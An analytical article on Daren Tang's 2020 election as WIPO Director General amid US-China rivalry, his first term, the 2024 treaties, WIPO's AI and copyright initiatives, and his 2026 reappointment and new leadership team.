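The election was also part of a wider contest over the leadership of UN agencies. Chinese nationals already led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies (food and agriculture, civil aviation, telecommunications and industrial development), more than nationals of any other country. In 2019 the Chinese candidate for the food and agriculture post had beaten the American-backed one by 108 votes to 12, which a State Department official described to Manson and Riordan as a "wake-up call". In January 2020 the department assigned a senior official, Mark Lambert,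 to counter Chinese influence at the UN. He was part of the American delegation in Geneva for the WIPO vote.

China replied a week before the vote. Its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, said Washington had made the election a "political game" and was trying everything to block Wang, although it had no candidate of its own. He also said the United States had warned small and medium-sized countries that voting for China could damage their relations with Washington or cost them loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. A foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, accused the United States of threatening to cut aid. Both statements appear in the South China Morning Post's *China says US is trying to block its candidate*.

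Neither man named a country that had received such a threat. The United States is the largest shareholder in both lenders but does not decide alone on ordinary loans, so a threat to stop one would have been partly bluff. It could more easily have carried out a threat to cut its own aid.

China was "reportedly" offering investment and jobs in return for votes for Wang, according to *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies*, an article on the political science site Good Authority. The article cited the election for head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as a precedent. China had forgiven debt owed by Cameroon the month before Cameroon withdrew its candidate, and US officials said China had threatened to block important exports from Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay.

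Each government probably made offers or threats to win votes, since both treated the post as strategically important. But the public evidence consists of reports from unnamed sources and one side's accusations, which is not enough to show that any particular country changed its vote.

Singapore ran its own, quieter campaign. *Singapore's Candidate for WIPO's Top Position* (2020), published by the country's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions a Geneva reception for Tang. Tang presented Singapore as a "bridge builder", which gave governments a reason to choose him that was unrelated to Washington.

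### The votes of 4 March

The committee met behind closed doors under its chair, the French ambassador François Rivasseau. According to WIPO's draft report of the session, *Projet de rapport* (2020), each delegate marked a ballot behind a screen, out of view of the cameras, and put it in an unmarked envelope. A ballot would not count if anyone had photographed or otherwise recorded it. Delegates from Namibia and Chile counted the votes, and after each round the ballots were destroyed in front of them.

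The draft report leaves out the first-round figures, but Knowledge Ecology International published them, and they add up to the committee's 83 members.

| Candidate | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daren Tang (Singapore) | 37 | 55 | +18 |
| Wang Binying (China) | 19 | 28 | +9 |
| Edward Kwakwa (Ghana) | 16 | Withdrew | |
| Marco Alemán (Colombia) | 7 | Withdrew | |
| Ivo Gagliuffi (Peru) | 4 | Eliminated | |

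Under the rules, four candidates could have gone on to the next round, but several delegations asked for time to consult. At two o'clock Ghana withdrew Kwakwa after talks with the African group, and an hour later Colombia withdrew Alemán. Neither country told its supporters in the meeting whom to vote for. After another break, the committee chose between Tang and Wang, with no abstentions or invalid ballots.

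By then the result was hardly in doubt. A majority was 42 votes, so Tang needed five more and Wang needed 23. Unless she took votes from Tang, she had to gain as many from the other candidates as Kwakwa and Alemán had received together.

The 27 votes that had gone to the other three candidates gave Tang a net gain of 18 and Wang a net gain of 9. If *x* countries switched from Tang to Wang and *y* switched from Wang to Tang, then 18 + *x* − *y* of the 27 chose Tang, which is two thirds only if *x* and *y* are equal. Nobody outside the delegations knows *x* or *y*, though both were probably small.

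The committee's membership list shows that rich countries friendly to Washington could not have elected Tang by themselves. Besides Singapore, the committee included 27 such countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, 17 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. Even if all 28 voted for Tang both times, at least nine of his first-round votes and 27 of his final votes came from the other 55 members. CIMPLE records that Tang told reporters after the vote that he had had "support from every part of the world", and at least a good deal of it must have come from outside the West.

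How much the US campaign affected the result is unclear. Manson and Riordan wrote that it "helped prevent" a Chinese victory, and Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group called the result "a big win for Washington". But the campaign began before both rounds, so there is no earlier vote for comparison. Wang's 19 votes were very few for a front runner. American pressure may have reduced her support, or she may never have had as much as the press believed.

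Tang's 18-vote lead in the first round shows that he didn't win only because the other candidates' supporters united against China at the end. But the American campaign could have brought him some of his 37 votes in that round. The small and medium-sized countries that Chen described, which were the most exposed to pressure from either side, were also among the 55 that gave Tang at least 27 votes.

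A secret ballot makes such pressure less effective. A government could promise its vote to both Washington and Beijing and then vote as it liked, and the ban on recording ballots meant that it could not prove its choice. Because withdrawals are public, American and European lobbying may have helped Tang most by persuading Japan and Estonia to withdraw their candidates, who would probably have appealed to many of the same countries as Tang. This is a guess, since both governments could have withdrawn them on their own after counting their likely votes.

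The American ambassador, Andrew Bremberg, told Reuters that the "overwhelming vote" showed the importance of protecting IP and of WIPO's independence. Institut Montaigne's *China and the UN System* (2020) called the result a "crushing defeat" for China. Chen insisted that it was "not a defeat", according to the Associated Press (2020), but he congratulated Tang. In the meeting, China promised to keep supporting WIPO's work.

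### Appointment in May

The General Assembly still had to make the appointment, and it had never rejected a nominee. It was due to meet with the Paris and Berne assemblies on 7 and 8 May 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic made a gathering in Geneva impossible. Member states agreed to decide in writing, which WIPO had never done for this post.

On 27 April the chair of the General Assembly sent governments two draft decisions, one to appoint Tang and one on the terms of his contract. Any state that objected had until 5 p.m. on 4 May to say so in writing, and none did, according to WIPO (2020). The decision of 8 May records that the three assemblies "unanimously decided" to appoint him, and WIPO announced that the appointment was by consensus. Silence counted as agreement, so the unanimity means that no government, including China's, objected in writing.

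## Director General: first term and reappointment, 2020–2026

Tang took office on 1 October 2020 and had to choose four Deputy Directors General and four Assistant Directors General. According to KEI's *Musical chairs* (2020), 49 people applied, about a quarter of them women, and he invited every applicant to an individual meeting. He kept Wang Binying, his main opponent in the election, as deputy for brands and designs. Three other former candidates became Assistant Directors General: Edward Kwakwa of Ghana, Marco Alemán of Colombia and Kenichiro Natsume, whose candidacy Japan had withdrawn before the vote.

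The result suited both governments that had fought over the post. China kept its deputy, while an American, Lisa Jorgenson, took over patents, including the unpublished applications that Washington had worried about. This may not have been much of a concession to the United States, because an American had headed either patents or copyright for fifteen years under what Knowledge Ecology International called an unwritten rule. The Coordination Committee approved the deputies and endorsed the assistants on 3 December, with China's support, for terms running from early 2021 to 30 September 2026, according to *WIPO Coordination Committee Seventy-Ninth (28th Extraordinary) Session Is Convened* (2020) by CNIPA, the Chinese IP office.

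### IP as an economic asset

Tang made a fourth assistant's post permanent and gave Alemán a new sector, "IP and Innovation Ecosystems". The proposal argued that WIPO should treat IP as a business and economic matter as well as a legal one. For example, a young software company may own little except its code, its brand and a few patents, and a bank that cannot value these will not lend against them. The new sector was to help researchers and small firms earn money from their IP, and to work on IP as an "asset class" that investors can value and trade. Tang had taken IPOS in the same direction in 2017.

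WIPO's Medium-Term Strategic Plan for 2022–2026 applied the idea to the whole organisation. It replaced the previous plan's nine goals with four pillars: explaining IP to the public, bringing governments and others together to shape the system, providing services and data, and helping countries, firms and communities use IP for growth. The old goals had started with WIPO's traditional work of developing legal rules and running the filing systems, while the new plan put people outside the profession first. WIPO later adopted its first action plan on IP and gender and its first youth strategy. Tang was still making the argument in May 2026, when he asked the International Trademark Association whether IP was "just for us", as Asia IP's *INTA 2026* (2026) reported.

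The published results are mostly counts. WIPO says its academy trained more than 600,000 people in four years, over 80 per cent of them from developing countries. Tang said in his *Speech at Opening of INTA Annual Meeting* (2026) that WIPO's services had handled more than two million items of IP in six years. Like the IPOS figures, these numbers measure only activity, and demand for filings depends far more on what companies invent than on who runs WIPO.

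India's praise is more useful because the same speech went on to criticise him. Its delegate told the Coordination Committee in July 2026 that Tang and his team had brought fresh ideas and worked hard to involve developing countries in IP, according to WIPO's *Draft Report* (2026).

Tang also changed the secretariat. WIPO merged four IT divisions, and in 2025 it appointed 43 women and 43 men. But Botswana complained that in nearly thirty years of membership it had never had a national on a fixed-term contract there. WIPO's head of human resources had already warned the committee that change would be slow because only about 600 posts are subject to geographical balance and most openings come from retirements and ordinary turnover.

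### The treaties of 2024

WIPO's members adopted two treaties in 2024, their first since 2015. They adopted the first, the Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge, in Geneva on 24 May. Genetic resources are plants, animals, microbes or material from them whose genes may be useful. Under the treaty, if a company seeks a patent on a drug based on a plant that a forest community has long used against fever, its application must name the country the plant came from and the community whose knowledge the company relied on. If the company does not know, it must name its immediate source or declare that it has no information.

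The disclosure duty is fairly light. Patent offices do not have to check what applicants disclose, and a country may cancel a patent for failure to disclose only if there was fraud. The treaty also does not require the company to pay the community. Its supporters expect disclosure to help examiners recognise inventions that are not new, and to help countries enforce their own laws on sharing profits. Colombia raised the subject in 1999, and negotiations began in 2001 and took 23 years.

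The Riyadh Design Law Treaty followed on 22 November. It covers the paperwork for registering the appearance of a product, such as a chair or a shoe. The treaty limits what an office may demand in an application, lets designers file up to twelve months after first showing a design, and gives them a second chance when they miss certain deadlines. It took nearly two decades to complete. States had an almost complete draft by 2014, but African countries wanted to be able to ask designers about any traditional knowledge they had used. The final text lets each country decide whether to ask.

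When Singapore nominated Tang for a second term, it called the adoption of the two treaties under his leadership an "unprecedented achievement", as former WIPO director Wend Wendland quotes in *WIPO's Director General for the Next Six Years Nominated* (Centre on Knowledge Governance, 2026). This is an exaggeration, since WIPO's members adopted two copyright treaties on a single day in December 1996, though at one conference.

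The draft treaties on genetic resources and designs both predated Tang's term. The genetic resources draft came from a 2019 text by Ian Goss, the Australian chair of the talks. The deadlock ended in July 2022, when the General Assembly decided to hold conferences on both treaties by 2024. Pairing them probably helped, because developing countries cared more about genetic resources and richer countries cared more about designs.

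Tang can claim some credit for what came next. His staff prepared the meetings and the papers, and success was not guaranteed, since WIPO's 2000 conference on the rights of film actors had failed. Wendland writes that the Director General and the secretariat often shape the organisation's priorities, whatever the convention's rules on who instructs whom. But Tang's support cannot have decided the matter in 2024, because he worked on the broadcasting treaty for three years as a committee chair and then had six more as head of WIPO, and it still has no conference.

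### What the campaigners had asked for

After Tang's nomination in 2020, campaign groups told Knowledge Ecology International what they wanted from him. Its director, James Love, complained that WIPO had moved some negotiations into off-the-record sessions, where people could not find out what their governments were asking for. Tang had relied on such sessions as a committee chair. There is little sign that he tried to abolish them, though he could not have done so because member states decide how they negotiate.

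The group's Geneva representative, Thiru Balasubramaniam, asked Tang to explain how WIPO would keep IP from blocking access to Covid-19 tests, drugs and vaccines. Governments argued over the issue at the WTO, which, unlike WIPO, had the power to grant a waiver and agreed on a limited one for vaccine patents in June 2022.

Tang had more power to grant Brook Baker's request. WIPO advises developing countries on their IP laws, and Baker wanted it to stop encouraging ever higher standards and to recommend strict tests for patents and the licensing of generic drugs. WIPO's summary of Tang's first term lists increased help with enforcing IP but doesn't mention medicines. The summary is only a short official biography, but it is a fair guide to what WIPO wanted to be known for.

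Several groups also asked for independence from rights holders. The best evidence of Tang's independence is the treaty on genetic resources, which places a duty on patent applicants that much of the drug industry had opposed. But WIPO still depends on fees from applicants for IP rights. Love had also wanted more economic analysis in WIPO's main work. Tang did bring in economics, though mostly as a reason to use IP. Love presumably meant analysis that could also count against stronger IP rights.

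On the day of Tang's reappointment, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for WIPO's next strategic plan to give priority to development, technology transfer and lower fees for poorer countries (*SC Statement to WIPO Assemblies on DG Reappointment, 21 April 2026*, 2026). It also asked for a broader view of innovation, beyond the role of IP. The same day, according to WIPO, Tang said he wanted IP to move "from the periphery to the center of all countries". He could agree to lower fees, at some cost to the budget. The broader view of innovation is harder for him to accept, because it challenges the idea behind his whole programme.

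### Artificial intelligence

Tang believes AI should help human creators and never replace them. At a copyright forum in Dunhuang, China, on 2 November 2026, he said the guiding rule must be that "the human creator remains at the center of the copyright system" (People's Daily Online, *Human creators must remain at center of copyright system*, 2026). He also sees opportunities in AI, and mentioned a short film by a self-taught Chinese creator that went viral abroad within four days. But he warned that AI could produce "a single monoculture" unless developers train it on diverse cultures (Fu, *WIPO chief*, 2026). He had similarly put the human creator at the core of the IP system in 2024, as ITU's *AI Governance Day* records. Hardly anyone at WIPO would disagree with this principle, partly because it does not settle whether developers must pay for the works they train on.

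WIPO's main new project, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, concerns the technical side of that problem. Tang presented it to member states in July 2025, and WIPO launched it on 17 March 2026, with more than 1,700 people registered (WIPO, 2026). It brings together over 90 experts from technology firms, rights holders, universities and civil society to discuss topics such as watermarks, access to data and ways of identifying who made a work, according to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Launch Event* (2026). In *Opening Remarks to Launch of WIPO’s AI Infrastructure Interchange*, Tang (2026) recalled that early railway networks were isolated from one another. The comparison is a good one because if every picture library marks its files differently, a developer who wants to pay for pictures has to deal with each library separately. On 9–10 November, WIPO also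 held its first Global Forum on IP and AI, which it plans to repeat every year. According to the Xinhua reporter Wang (2026), in *首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战*, Tang asked there what IP should protect in the age of AI, how the system could adapt faster, and how creators, developers and the public could agree on licences and payment.

None of this binds anyone. A rule on AI training would need a treaty, which states would have to negotiate and ratify, and their copyright committee works by consensus. Countries have already adopted different rules, and Singapore's exception for data analysis lets firms copy works without a licence. Technical standards are easier because companies can adopt them without waiting for governments. They can also become the rules in practice, and the Centre on Knowledge Governance asks in *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure* whether member states will have a meaningful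 say in them.

### A second term almost unopposed

The chair of the Coordination Committee invited nominations on 24 July 2025, and two had arrived by the deadline of 24 October. Singapore proposed Tang, and Haiti then proposed Johanny Stanley Joseph, a lawyer with a doctorate specialising in IP and long experience in Haiti's public administration. On 27 January 2026 both men presented to the committee and answered questions, some received in advance. The meeting was private and produced no written report, according to Wendland.

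The committee had set aside two days for the vote but needed only a few hours. On 12 February, 81 members chose Tang and two chose Joseph, with no abstentions or invalid ballots, according to WIPO's *Report* (2026). Haiti was there only as an observer, so both of Joseph's votes came from other countries. The General Assembly and the Paris and Berne assemblies appointed Tang on 21 April, for a term that ends on 30 September 2032.

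WIPO's *Election of the Director General in 2026* lists Tang and another man as candidates, though some reports describe Tang as the only one. He was the only nominee before the assemblies in April because the committee sends them one name at a time.

It is unclear why no stronger rival stood. Wendland called Tang's re-election "almost certain" but did not say why. Incumbency alone doesn't explain it, since Gurry had to defeat candidates from Nigeria, Panama and Estonia when he sought a second term in 2014. Colombia told the committee in July 2026 that the result reflected members' satisfaction with Tang. This is direct testimony, but Tang had just proposed to keep a Colombian national as an assistant. The 81 votes are also consistent with Colombia's explanation, but they show only that members preferred Tang to Joseph.

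Any further explanation is guesswork. The United States had supported Tang in 2020 and China had kept its deputy, so neither had an obvious reason to replace him. Four of the nine other governments that put forward candidates in 2020 (China, Ghana, Colombia and Japan) had since seen those candidates serve under him. Governments hoping for a place in the next team also had little to gain by opposing him, since he would choose it. The treaties had given both rich and poor countries something they wanted.

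### The second team

Tang asked for applications two days after his appointment. He received 44, ten of them from women, and interviewed 34 people in June, including nine of the women. He announced his choices on 2 July.

| Sector | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and technology (deputy) | Lisa Jorgenson, United States | Laura Peter, United States |
| Brands and designs (deputy) | Wang Binying, China | Shen Changyu, China |
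| Copyright (deputy) | Sylvie Forbin, France | Pascal Faure, France |
| Regional and national development (deputy) | Hasan Kleib, Indonesia | Mzukisi Qobo, South Africa |
| Infrastructure and platforms (assistant) | Kenichiro Natsume, Japan | Kenichiro Natsume, Japan |
| Global challenges and partnerships (assistant) | Edward Kwakwa, Ghana | Andrew Staines, United Kingdom |
| IP and innovation ecosystems (assistant) | Marco Alemán, Colombia | Marco Alemán, Colombia |
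| Administration and management (assistant) | Andrew Staines, United Kingdom | Chitra Narayanaswamy, Switzerland |

Three of the new deputies come from national IP offices: Shen had led China's, Faure had led France's, and Peter had been deputy head of the American one. Qobo was South Africa's ambassador to the WTO, and Narayanaswamy had worked at WIPO since 1999. According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO Director General Announces Leadership Appointments for 2026*, the number of women fell from three to two, and developed countries now hold five of the eight posts, up from four.

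The committee approved the deputies and gave favourable advice on the assistants in July, after a long discussion. Brazil said that some nationalities were being treated as "captive owners" of the posts. Germany regretted that Tang had passed over its female candidate. India pointed out that, for the first time in decades, nobody from the 46-member Asia-Pacific Group would head a sector (China and Japan do not belong to it). Argentina said that the documents did not explain Tang's choices and that this reduced the committee's role to a formality. Russia asked what had happened to the informal consultations he had promised.

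Tang answered that balance was "a factor, but it is not the only factor", and that he was putting together a team that would serve all members regardless of nationality. On consultations, he said he had released the names a week early and telephoned many governments. This is a weak answer, because he had already made his choices by then. Most of the governments with a national on the list supported it, and the African Group welcomed it, while the complaints came largely from countries that had gained nothing. The table still supports Brazil's point, since the American, Chinese and French deputies have each been succeeded by a compatriot in the same job.

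Third World Network was more concerned about who got which sector. The United States and France kept patents and copyright, where WIPO does much of its work on new rules, while the African deputy received development. The group fears this will favour countries that want stronger IP rights. WIPO's staff cannot adopt rules, but they write the papers from which states negotiate, so the concern is reasonable, though nobody can test it yet.

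Apart from the AI forum, the most visible event of the new term so far has been Tang's visit to China. On 4 November he met the premier, Li Qiang, in Beijing and said that WIPO was willing to deepen cooperation with China, and to promote cooperation under the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment programme. He also called China's experience in IP a useful reference for other countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier meets director general of WIPO* (2026). Mark Cohen had objected to similar praise from Gurry. Heads of UN agencies are usually polite to their hosts, and Xinhua is a state agency that chose what to report, so a few sentences from one meeting are weak evidence of Tang's policy. They do suggest that Tang, Washington's preferred candidate in 2020, gets on better with Beijing than that year's campaign implied.
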